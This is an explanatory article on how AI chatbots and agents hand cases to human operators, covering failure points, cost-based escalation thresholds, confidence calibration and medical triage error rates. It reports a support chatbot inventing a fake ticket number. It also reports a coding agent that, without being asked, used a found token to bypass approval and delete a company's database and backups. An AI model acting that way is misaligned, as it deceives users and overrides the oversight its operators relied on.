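# Escalation and handoff from AI assistants and agents to human operators

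## What happens when an AI system passes a case to a person

Escalation is an AI system's decision to pass a case, a question or an action to a person instead of settling it itself. The handoff is the transfer that follows, in which a person receives the case, understands it and takes responsibility for it. Companies build escalation into customer-service chatbots, medical symptom checkers and coding agents (programs that write and run software on a user's behalf) because these systems make mistakes, and some mistakes do far more harm than taking a few minutes of someone's time. The person who receives the case, called the receiving operator, may be a support agent, a nurse or a developer. Automated cars hand control to a driver, and robotaxis can call on a remote assistant. In all these settings, escalation helps only if the case reaches someone who can still do something about it.

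Daniel Fisk Bennett, a content creator in Washington State, needed Facebook to change his page name to his legal name so that he could get paid. According to the broadcaster KIRO 7, he spent days messaging Facebook's support chatbot and pressed for a call or an email from a human. The chatbot told him it was escalating the matter and gave him a case number. When he asked whether it had made the ticket up, it said that it had generated a fake case ID and created no ticket. That answer was generated text, like the promise to escalate, so it doesn't establish whether a ticket existed, and Meta, Facebook's owner, did not respond to the station. The fix took about a month and came while KIRO 7 was interviewing him.

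The symptom checker in the second case is ChatGPT Health, which a team led by the physician Ashwin Ramaswamy tested on written patient descriptions. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that, for a description of a person with asthma, the chatbot's own explanation pointed to the first signs of respiratory failure, yet it told the person to wait instead of getting emergency care. A real patient might have followed that advice and stayed at home.

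A coding agent at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the production database and its backups with a single command, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The founder says the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In the cloud provider Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete anything, that it used an access token it found on the customer's machine, and that Railway has since recovered all the data. Gizmodo quotes a text the agent produced afterwards, stating that it "should have asked you first". Such a text is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did, but it fairly describes the missing step.

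### The chain from trouble to a closed case

Every handoff runs through the same seven links, and each can break in its own way.

1. The system notices trouble. This fails when a wrong answer comes with no sign of doubt.
2. The system decides to escalate. It may register the danger and carry on regardless.
3. The system alerts someone. The message may go nowhere, or into a queue that nobody watches.
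4. The person picks up. Everyone on duty may be busy until help no longer matters.
5. The person understands the case. They may have the full transcript in front of them and still misjudge what is wrong.
6. The person acts. They may lack the skill or the authority, or approve whatever the system proposes.
7. Someone closes the case or returns it to the system. Two parties may each believe that the other has it.

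The Facebook exchange failed at the alert. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that most vendors of support agents offer a working transfer to staff as a standard function. The Facebook agent apparently had none. Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that a fake ticket number is a valid solution for a chatbot whose training rewards satisfied users. The remedy is mostly plain software engineering. The agent should say "I have escalated this" only after the ticket system has returned a number.

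Mitchell also describes an AI agent that failed to notice an error. The toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer a new price of $69.50 for 24 rolls, a typo for 48. When the customer queried it, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong price. The agent treated the question as routine, although the customer's surprise and a price that had more than doubled were both reasons to check.

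In the other two cases, the failure came in deciding whether to involve a person. ChatGPT Health had the warning signs in its own output. The PocketOS agent had a written rule against running destructive commands in git, the version-control tool, unless the user explicitly asked for them, and the text Gizmodo quotes cites this rule. But nothing enforced it. Railway's interface accepted the agent's valid token and carried out the deletion at once, so the agent alone decided whether to ask first.

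Builders give less attention to the later steps of a handoff, partly because these look like the staff's responsibility. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) examines three commercial products, Microsoft Copilot Studio, Intercom Fin and Salesforce Agentforce. Copilot Studio and Agentforce pass on the conversation history and Fin can add a generated summary, but none of the products' documentation establishes that the person receiving the case has understood it. That person needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A transcript mostly supplies material for the first of these.

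A person who understands the case may still decide badly. People get used to requests, misread the risk, or approve the agent's confidently worded recommendation without scrutiny. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore treats human involvement as a control with its own failure modes. People who rarely handle a task also lose practice at it, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued about industrial automation in the 1980s.

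A handoff can fail often even when each of its seven links is fairly reliable. If each link holds 95 times in 100 and failures are independent, the chance that all seven hold is 0.95 to the seventh power, or about 0.70, so roughly 30 of every 100 cases that needed a person go wrong somewhere. Safety engineers call this failure rate the probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that a safety function fails when it is needed. Its inverse, the risk reduction factor, would be only about 3.3. In practice, failures are not independent, since a flood of trivial alerts makes people both slower to pick up cases and quicker to approve them.

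### Four forms of human involvement

"A human in the loop" can mean at least four arrangements, which differ in how much of the case moves to the person.

In the lightest kind of handoff, the system keeps the case and asks a person for one missing fact or choice. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a set of rules for shared work between people and AI agents, gives the example of a customer who has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks a member of staff a short question with fixed options, and continues with a default answer if no reply comes within a set time. Answering takes very little effort, but the person sees very little of the case, so they are unlikely to spot a mistake elsewhere in it.

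In an approval handoff, the system works out what to do, then asks a person for permission before one step. Railway's own assistant, for example, holds all destructive operations until the user has reviewed them. The PocketOS agent bypassed this review by calling an older interface directly. An approval step protects only the routes where someone has installed it. It also invites rubber-stamping more than the other forms of handoff do, because the proposal is ready and agreeing takes one click.

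In a full handoff, the operator takes over the whole case, including responsibility for it. The operator needs to know the original goal, what the system tried and why it stopped, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes all three in its minimal handoff package. The case also needs exactly one owner at any moment. In its example of a shift change between two workers, CHAP handles this by reassigning tasks only after the incoming worker has accepted them. Some systems pass a case to a second AI agent before any human sees it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a medical design in which a caregiver agent decides whether to involve a clinician, which adds another point where the case can stop.

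When review happens afterwards, the system finishes without escalating, and a person later inspects all of its work or a sample. This is the main way to find cases that the system should have escalated but didn't. However, review can repair only mistakes that someone can still undo. Who Gives A Crap could send its customer a correction, but later review can't undo the harm to a patient with respiratory failure who waited too long.

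### Missed and needless escalations

An escalation is missed when the system keeps a case it should have passed to a person, and needless when the system passes on a case it could have settled correctly. These two errors and the two correct decisions form a two-by-two table.

| | The system keeps the case | The system passes it to a person |
|---|---|---|
| **The system would have been right** | Correct automation: no extra cost | Needless escalation: a person's time |
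| **The system would have been wrong** | Missed escalation: the cost of the error | Correct escalation: a person's time, and a chance to avoid the error |

The table leaves out decisions that the AI would get right but that belong with a person because they exceed the system's authority. CHAP has a category for these cases. A system that keeps such a case has also missed an escalation.

Missed escalations tend to be harder to notice than needless ones, which add to the staff's workload. Many support departments track the deflection rate, the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a member of staff. A customer who gives up raises that rate just as much as one whose problem is solved. Fisk Bennett's dozens of messages would have counted as a success whenever he stopped writing.

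In medicine, under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means advising more. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 60 patient descriptions, each under 16 sets of conditions, and compared its 960 responses with the judgement of three physicians. The chatbot under-triaged 52% of true emergencies and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Because the cases were invented, these rates give little indication of how often real users get bad advice. If the chatbot had made mostly one kind of error, its builders could have corrected it by changing the point at which it sends people to a doctor. Since it often made both, that change would reduce one error but increase the other.

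That point is the escalation threshold, the estimated chance of being right below which the system passes the case to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assigns a loss to each outcome. Escalating a case carries a loss because it uses a person's labour, keeping a case and getting it wrong carries a larger one, and keeping it and getting it right carries none. If the loss from an error is four times the loss from an escalation, the best threshold is 75%. At that level, one kept case in four goes wrong, so the average loss from keeping a case equals the loss from escalating it. The model assumes the person's answer is always correct, which makes escalation look better than it is when the later steps in the handoff are unreliable.

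An escalation threshold works well only if the system's confidence estimates are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the system is right. When a well-calibrated system reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. An overconfident system fails to escalate some cases that it should, and an underconfident one escalates needlessly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They first measured how often each model escalated when told how accurate predictions were for that kind of case. Then they withheld the accuracy figure and inferred the model's confidence from its escalation rate. The model overestimated its accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

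Averages can hide this. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was 80% overall, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but in single conditions its implied accuracy ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Thresholds varied as widely between models. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases at an accuracy of 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026, and the exact figures will not carry over to newer ones. But neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold, and this is probably true of newer models too, so a team has to measure the model it intends to use.

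### How long a case can wait

The time budget is the time between the request for help and the moment when help comes too late. It varies widely between settings. A question about a page name can wait for days, although the law may set a shorter deadline than the problem requires. From January 2027, California gives large businesses 15 minutes to connect a customer with a person or book a call-back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). In a case of impending respiratory failure, the patient needed an emergency department immediately, but ChatGPT Health recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. A patient who follows such advice uses up the time budget before anyone has asked for help.

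Researchers have studied this problem most closely in driving. In Level 3 driving, the car drives itself under set conditions and the human may look away, even to watch a video, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. The central difficulty is the same as in any handoff, since a person with no recent view of events has to grasp them and act at short notice, but here researchers can easily time the response. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers and distinguishes the time a person needs from the time the system gives them, which designers of other systems often conflate.

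Designers also choose what the system does between asking for help and getting it. In a safe waiting state, the system does something that causes little harm while it waits. In the sequence that Liang and colleagues describe, the automated car begins to slow down as it issues the request. A coding agent can stop before the risky step if nothing else that is running depends on it. CHAP's default answer serves the same purpose, but only where the default is the harmless option. Leaving the customer's second order active is harmless because it is easy to correct the next day, whereas a cancellation may not be.

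When an AI system doesn't wait for a person's decision, the software around it can sometimes provide the delay. Before the PocketOS incident, a deletion through Railway's API took effect immediately, which left no time for a person to intervene. Railway has since changed the API so that deleted data stays recoverable for 48 hours, which gives users time to notice a deletion that an agent made without asking.

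## Deciding which cases go to a person

Four things can trigger an escalation: a fixed rule about the topic or action, a request from the user, a low estimate of the system's chance of being right, and signs that the system is not making progress. Each trigger misses different cases, so most systems need more than one.

### What each trigger misses

A fixed rule specifies in advance which cases go to a person. A bank's chatbot might pass on every report of fraud, and a coding agent might have to ask before it deletes anything. If ordinary software enforces these rules, they work even when the model detects no problem. The PocketOS agent had no such enforcement. Fixed rules suit actions that nobody can undo. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an irreversible step leaves fewer options for whoever takes over, so help is most valuable before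 the agent takes that step. But a rule covers only the cases its writers anticipated. It also treats all those cases alike, so a rule strict enough to catch one dangerous refund may send hundreds of ordinary ones to staff.

A user who asks for a person often has information that the system lacks, such as that the answer is wrong or that their situation is unusual. Escalating on request doesn't help people who can't tell that something is wrong. The Who Gives A Crap customer could see that the price had more than doubled, but a patient who reads calm advice to wait may have no reason to doubt it. A coding agent that works overnight may have no user watching.

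Estimated confidence can catch cases that nobody listed, but it misses confident errors. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, simulated a weak model that could hand over to a stronger one, and gave some of the failing cases the same signals as successful ones. As the share of these disguised failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, so anyone monitoring only escalations would have thought the system was improving.

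An agent shows lack of progress when it repeats a failing command, switches back and forth between two states or uses up its allowance of steps. Lin and colleagues describe research on agents that navigate by camera images and written directions, in which the rise and fall of uncertainty during a run signalled stagnation and growing detours before the run failed. A trigger based on lack of progress misses an agent that moves smoothly towards the wrong result, as the PocketOS agent did when it deleted a database in nine seconds.

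Asking a model how the work is going is a poor substitute for counting failed attempts. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate a coding agent's chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a task. The estimates fell during the run in 71% of tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5. They fell about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed, and the average estimates for the two groups stayed within five percentage points of each other.

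### Deriving the threshold

A confidence trigger needs a number, and the number follows from the costs. Let *p* be the chance that the system is right, *W* the cost of a wrong action and *L* the cost of a person's time. Keeping the case costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average. Passing it to a person who always gets it right costs *L*. Escalating is therefore cheaper when *L* is less than (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to:

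*p* < 1 − *L*/*W*

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces the idea of deferring some cases to a person to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer.

Real staff make mistakes, and waiting for them costs something. If the person errs at rate *e* and the delay costs *D*, passing the case on costs *L* + *D* + *eW*. Comparing this with (1 − *p*)*W* gives a lower threshold:

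*p* < 1 − *e* − (*L* + *D*)/*W*

Suppose a wrong refund decision costs a company $200. Handing a case to an employee costs $8 in staff time and $10 in goodwill lost to the delay, and employees get 5% of cases wrong.

| Costs included | Calculation | Escalate below |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 1 − 8/200 | 0.96 |
| Staff time and staff errors | 1 − 0.05 − 8/200 | 0.91 |
| Staff time, staff errors and delay | 1 − 0.05 − 18/200 | 0.86 |

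Suppose the system has a 90% chance of getting a case right, and a mistake costs $200. Keeping the case costs $20 on average. Escalating it costs $28 on average: $8 for staff time, $10 for the delay and $10 for the 5% chance that the person makes a mistake. The simple formula would send this case to a person, which costs $8 more on average than keeping it.

If a mistake costs only $20 instead of $200, the threshold drops to 0.05 and almost nothing is worth escalating. The threshold rises with the cost of a mistake, but never above 1 − *e*. Even for a $20,000 mistake it is just under 0.95, so by this formula a company should never escalate a case that its system gets right 96% of the time to a person who is right 95% of the time. That conclusion assumes that a person's mistake costs as much as the system's and that only the outcome matters. Where the law or the company's own policy reserves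 a decision for a person, a fixed rule has to override the formula.

The rate *e* has to cover the whole handoff, including cases that nobody picks up. If the handoff loses 30% of cases, as the seven-link chain described earlier does, and each lost case ends as badly as a wrong action, the threshold in the refund example falls to about 0.61. The system would then keep some cases that it gets wrong more than a third of the time, which is a reason to repair the handoff before accepting that threshold. Lin and colleagues cite a study of safety-critical systems in which stale data, ambiguous handoffs to people and slow coordination contributed more to several failures than model error did.

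Sometimes the system lacks only a fact that the user could supply, and asking for it takes much less effort than transferring the case. Lin and colleagues describe a rule in which the agent picks the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if that reduction is worth the interruption.

### Learning when the person will do better

In selective prediction, a model answers the cases where it is confident enough and abstains on the rest. Its designers measure how the error rate changes with the share of cases it answers, but the method doesn't describe what happens to the others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) described a broader approach they called learning to defer. It trains the system on the past decisions of the person who takes over, as well as on the correct answers, so that it learns where the person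 is weak. They proved that selective prediction is the special case in which the person does equally well on everything.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on a type that lacks pigment. If the doctor does even worse on that type, the model should answer even when its confidence is low. To test the idea, they used records of criminal defendants and of patients, with a second model standing in for the person. In one version, they made the stand-in unreliable for one group, such as younger defendants, by flipping 30% of its decisions about that group. The system that had learned to defer sent the stand-in fewer cases from that group and more from the others. The best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the stand-in alone.

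According to Mozannar and Sontag, when only accuracy counts, the optimal rule is to defer if the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. An obvious way to apply this rule is to train one model for the task and another to predict the person's errors, then compare their confidence. On a set of small photographs, with a simulated annotator who was right 95.2% of the time, this method reached 95.1% accuracy and sent about a fifth of the images to the annotator. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together reached 96.3%, because the classifier could concentrate on images where people tend to make mistakes, but it sent the annotator about half the images. Which method is better depends on what the annotator's time costs, which this experiment set at zero.

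Combining two decision-makers can also make a bias worse. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, a classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets more often when they were in African-American English. The gap was about 23 percentage points for the classifier and 3 for the simulated person, but it grew to 45 when the more confident of the two decided each case. A team therefore has to measure the combined system's errors for each group, because it can't infer them from separate figures for the model and the staff.

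The person's error rate *e* should also be measured on the cases the system passes on, because these are harder than average. In Shaikh's experiment with real models, a small coding model handed over to a larger one, with no person involved. The larger model failed 19% of all 257 programming tasks, but 44% of those the small one had failed. Two models of the same family probably share more weaknesses than a model and a person do, so the gap may be smaller with human staff.

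Shaikh calls the method Bayesian self-escalation. The small model updates an estimate of its eventual success as it writes, and hands the task to the stronger model when the estimate falls below a threshold. The final threshold has the same form as the one above: the stronger model's chance of being right minus the ratio of the handover cost to the error cost. In the coding test, which used a fixed threshold of 50%, the small model handed over 37% of tasks and overall accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.7%.

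People's reliability also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If the refund clerk's error rate rose by the same 11 points, the threshold would fall from 0.86 to 0.75. Mou and colleagues built a system that takes the person's recent record into account. In tests with simulated experts, it beat the standard method on images, chest X-rays and hate speech. In a real workplace, giving a tired reviewer a break might work better than sending them fewer cases.

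The penalty for delay also changes, since each case added to a queue makes later ones wait longer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed penalty for escalation with one that depends on how many cases are already waiting. The busier the staff, the less confident the system needs to be to handle a case itself, and once the queue is full it handles every new case. This rule minimises the total penalty, but it can also let a staff shortage lower safety standards without anyone deciding to lower them.

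### Whether language models follow the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models escalate as the simple formula recommends. Their records of human decisions covered hotel cancellations, loan approvals, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a viewer rated higher, and whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. A prediction counted as correct if it matched what the people had done. They tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families.

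In the first turn of each trial, the model read a scenario and a sentence saying how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind, then made a prediction. In the second turn, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran 250 scenarios per condition in the main tests and fitted a line to each model's escalation rates. The model's implicit threshold was the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%.

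These thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if told that the prediction was certain to be right. Models escalated the self-driving dilemmas, which the researchers kept apart as a check, almost as a fixed rule based on topic. The six models tested on them escalated between 68% and 98% of the time, and removing the accuracy figure made little difference for most.

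Without the accuracy figure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, but this did not always lead them to escalate too few cases. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were right 97% of the time and still escalated most cases. A team therefore has to measure a model's confidence and its caution separately.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct two of the models with prompts. They set the penalty for an error at four times the penalty for an escalation, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right was below 75%. They counted how often each model chose the option with the lower expected penalty.

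| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first and third rows are a slightly unfair test because the models weren't given the cost ratio. Comparing the second and fourth rows is more useful. Qwen3.5-9B hardly used the cost ratio until it was also allowed more reasoning, whereas GPT-5-mini gained 11 points from the ratio alone. The runs with more reasoning covered only 50 scenarios per condition, so small differences mean little. Even in the best result, about one in eight decisions was wrong, even though the prompt included both the accuracy figure and the costs.

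Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, did much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy figure from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above one. The model then chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including those about films, which were not in its training examples.

This near-perfect result depends on the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without it, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84% on the hotel and loan cases. The model went through the same steps but made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. A made-up figure often leads to the right choice at extreme cost ratios, but when an error cost four times as much as an escalation, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning had taught the model to apply the formula, which a line of ordinary code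 can do. Getting a trustworthy estimate of the chance of being right is harder.

### Where the estimate can come from

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model itself, but on long tasks its estimate is often far too high. Kaddour and colleagues had models review finished patches for 100 difficult programming tasks, using the same model for the reviewer as for the agent that wrote the patch. Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% and achieved 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Across all the methods used to ask for estimates, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so escalating only cases with estimates below 70% would have missed most failures. Newer models have since replaced all three.

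Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate made the estimates more realistic. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average gap between stated and actual success fell from 42 points to 30. Correcting the original estimates against known outcomes reduced the gap to 1 point. But this correction doesn't change the order of the estimates, and the model had given similar estimates to tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. If every task gets an estimate of 35% and 35% of tasks succeed, the estimates are perfectly calibrated but can't help choose which tasks go to a person, because any threshold would send either all of them or none.

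A useful score must therefore also rank successes above failures. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) measures how often different scores do this, using five models and 478 tasks in which an agent uses software tools over several turns. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

- **Token probabilities** come from the likelihood that the model assigned to each piece of text it produced. Results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecoms tasks, one such score reached 0.73 when averaged over all turns and 0.23 when taken from the first turn alone.
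- **Self-assessment** asks the model whether the run succeeded. It was the best cheap method in most settings.
- **Agreement between repeated runs** was often the best method overall. It needed three extra runs of each task, which is practical only where a run has no lasting effects.

None of the three was reliable for every model and every kind of task, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

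A confidence threshold that a team has tested on short tasks may fail on long ones. If an agent is 98% sure of each of 20 steps and the steps are independent, it has only a 67% chance of getting them all right. In practice, the steps are linked, because an early mistake affects what follows. Lin and colleagues found that multiplying the confidence of each step overestimated success on short question-answering tasks, and that the links between steps had a substantial effect on long tasks. In runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averages over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in later steps.

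Even an accurate forecast of failure doesn't guarantee that stepping in will help. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), a study of when to steer language-model agents, found that steering did not always help most at the step where the agent went wrong. For an escalation path, it is therefore useful to record whether cases turned out better after a person took over, at each point where the system could have asked for help.

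Saketos and colleagues analyse a problem with building that record from live cases. The system gets feedback only when it escalates, because nobody checks the cases it handles itself. If a few lucky early results make it overestimate its accuracy on some type of case, it stops escalating that type and the error goes uncorrected. They solve this with a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which starts at zero and rises only as people review cases, so a new system escalates heavily at first. A simpler safeguard is to have people check a small random sample of the cases the system handles itself, including those where its confidence is highest.

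## Setting the threshold in medical triage

Triage sorts patients by how soon they need care. When a chatbot does this for people at home, it also decides whether to escalate, because advice to go to an emergency department passes the case to a person, while advice to rest keeps it with the system. Published under-triage rates for AI tools range from zero to 100%. This range reflects differences in both the tools and how under-triage is counted, so anyone using these rates to set a threshold needs to know how each was calculated.

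### What the rates measure

A triage scale might have four levels: home care, a doctor's appointment within weeks, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and the emergency department now. Advice below the correct level is under-triage, and advice above it is over-triage. Dividing missed emergencies by all emergencies gives the chance that a patient with an emergency is under-triaged. Dividing all under-triaged cases by all cases gives an overall rate that depends heavily on the share of emergencies in the test. If 2% of users have an emergency and the rest need only home care, a tool that told everyone to stay at home would miss every emergency and still have an overall under-triage rate of 2%.

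The effect appears in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which tested three chatbots on 150 respiratory questions. A third of the questions were high-risk, meaning that the patient needed emergency care at once. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all questions but 8% of the high-risk ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 9.3% and 16%, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% and 22%. The gap would probably be wider in a real service, where far fewer than a third of questions are that serious.

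The correct level is also a matter of judgement. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) tested chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases that a language model had written to fit intended levels of urgency. Fifty clinicians rated the cases independently, and two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of the cases written as emergencies and 8.1% of the cases that at least three quarters of the clinicians rated as emergencies.

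Definitions vary even more in studies with real patients. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found only four studies that met its criteria. All four tested symptom checkers built on fixed rules or decision trees, so the results may not apply to chatbots based on language models. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%, but the studies behind these ranges counted different things.

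| Study | What counted as under-triage | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Any level below the nurse's | 17.2% of 877 | 29% of 877 |
| Netherlands | No advice to call a doctor when a telephone nurse would have given it | 11% of 126 | 8% of 126 |
| Canada | A missed urgent case that could have led to harm, as judged by a physician | 2% of 581 | 27% of 281 emergency department patients |
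| United States | No emergency advice to a patient who went to an emergency department within 48 hours | 2 of 16 | Not reported |

The Finnish study also reports that 97.6% of the tool's advice was safe, although the tool under-triaged 17.2% of cases. Advice counted as unsafe only when the nurse judged the case urgent and the tool advised non-urgent care or self-care. In the American study, 53% of the patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have had no emergency, and others may have ignored good advice, so later visits are an imperfect standard too.

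Alamoudi and colleagues recalculated the results of three of the studies using one definition, based only on whether the patient should contact a professional. The pooled under-triage rate was 5.9%, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.8% to 32.6%, is too wide to help anyone choose a threshold.

### What one more caught emergency costs

Suppose 10,000 people use a triage tool and 200 of them (2%) have an emergency. At its standard setting, the tool catches 90% of the emergencies and needlessly sends 10% of everyone else to an emergency department. At a more cautious setting, it catches 97% of the emergencies but sends 30% of everyone else.

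| | Standard setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 180 | 194 |
| Emergencies missed | 20 | 6 |
| People sent needlessly | 980 | 2,940 |
| Share of those sent who have an emergency | 15.5% | 6.2% |

The cautious setting catches 14 more emergencies and refers 1,960 more people needlessly, or 140 needless referrals for each extra emergency caught. It is the better choice only if missing an emergency does more than 140 times as much harm as a needless referral. Under the general threshold formula, the system would keep a case only when it was more than 99% sure that the patient could safely stay at home. This may be right for a condition that kills within hours. But needless referrals take up patients' time and also crowd the department, which makes everyone wait longer, including people with emergencies.

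The ratio also depends on how common emergencies are. Each extra emergency caught would come with about 26 needless referrals if 10% of users had an emergency, and about 1,400 if 0.2% did. A threshold that suits a hospital's telephone line may therefore send far too many people to hospital if the same tool is used in an app that people open for minor complaints such as sore throats.

A tool that ranks patients by urgency more accurately can catch more emergencies with fewer false alarms. Researchers often measure ranking by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and found an AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical illness.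 They warn that a good AUC does not establish how a tool performs at any particular threshold. In their scenario model, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. The ratio of added false alarms to added catches is far below 140 to one, but these projections depend on assumed thresholds and an assumed rate of illness.

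Current chatbots seem to differ more in where they set their thresholds than in how well they rank cases. The 15 chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested put the psychiatric cases in similar order, but the share they placed at exactly the right level ranged from 42% to 72%. Of 786 errors, 763 were over-triage, and the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The researchers then gave each chatbot a rule that converted its answers to different levels without changing their order. On reworded messages about the same cases, these rules raised average accuracy from 51% to 68%, and none of the 13 chatbots in this test missed more emergencies than before. Because the test reused the same cases, nobody yet knows whether the rules would work for new patients.

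The chatbots' stated confidence would have been useless for setting a threshold, because they reported high confidence in 96% of their answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency. In most of those 23, the chatbot described a severe decline or a patient who could no longer stay safe, but still advised seeking an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, often on the grounds that the patient was not suicidal or violent.

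### The two patients behind the 52% figure

The finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Their 60 descriptions were 30 scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added test results or examination findings. The 16 sets of conditions varied the patient's race, sex, obstacles to care and comments from friends or family. Of the 960 responses, only 64 concerned a clear emergency, and these came from two scenarios. One patient had worsening asthma, and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The study's figures give this breakdown of the 33 under-triaged responses:

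| | Symptoms only | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses. The under-triage rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis, so the 52% average is far from both. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health under-triaged none of them in 128 responses. Including them would have lowered the overall rate to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers choose.

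The pattern suggests that the model recognised classic emergencies but did poorly when the danger came from how an illness was progressing. If so, a list of classic red-flag symptoms would mostly catch cases that the model already catches, and a rule that looks for signs of deterioration would be more useful. For example, the asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief, and ordinary software could check for that.

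Over-triage in this study was milder than in the worked example. When ChatGPT Health over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home, it mostly advised an appointment, and it sent none of them to an emergency department. Test results reduced over-triage of these patients from 95% to 34%. In borderline cases where the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. Shifting the whole scale would reduce either over-triage or under-triage and increase the other, but a builder can adjust each of the three boundaries between the four levels separately.

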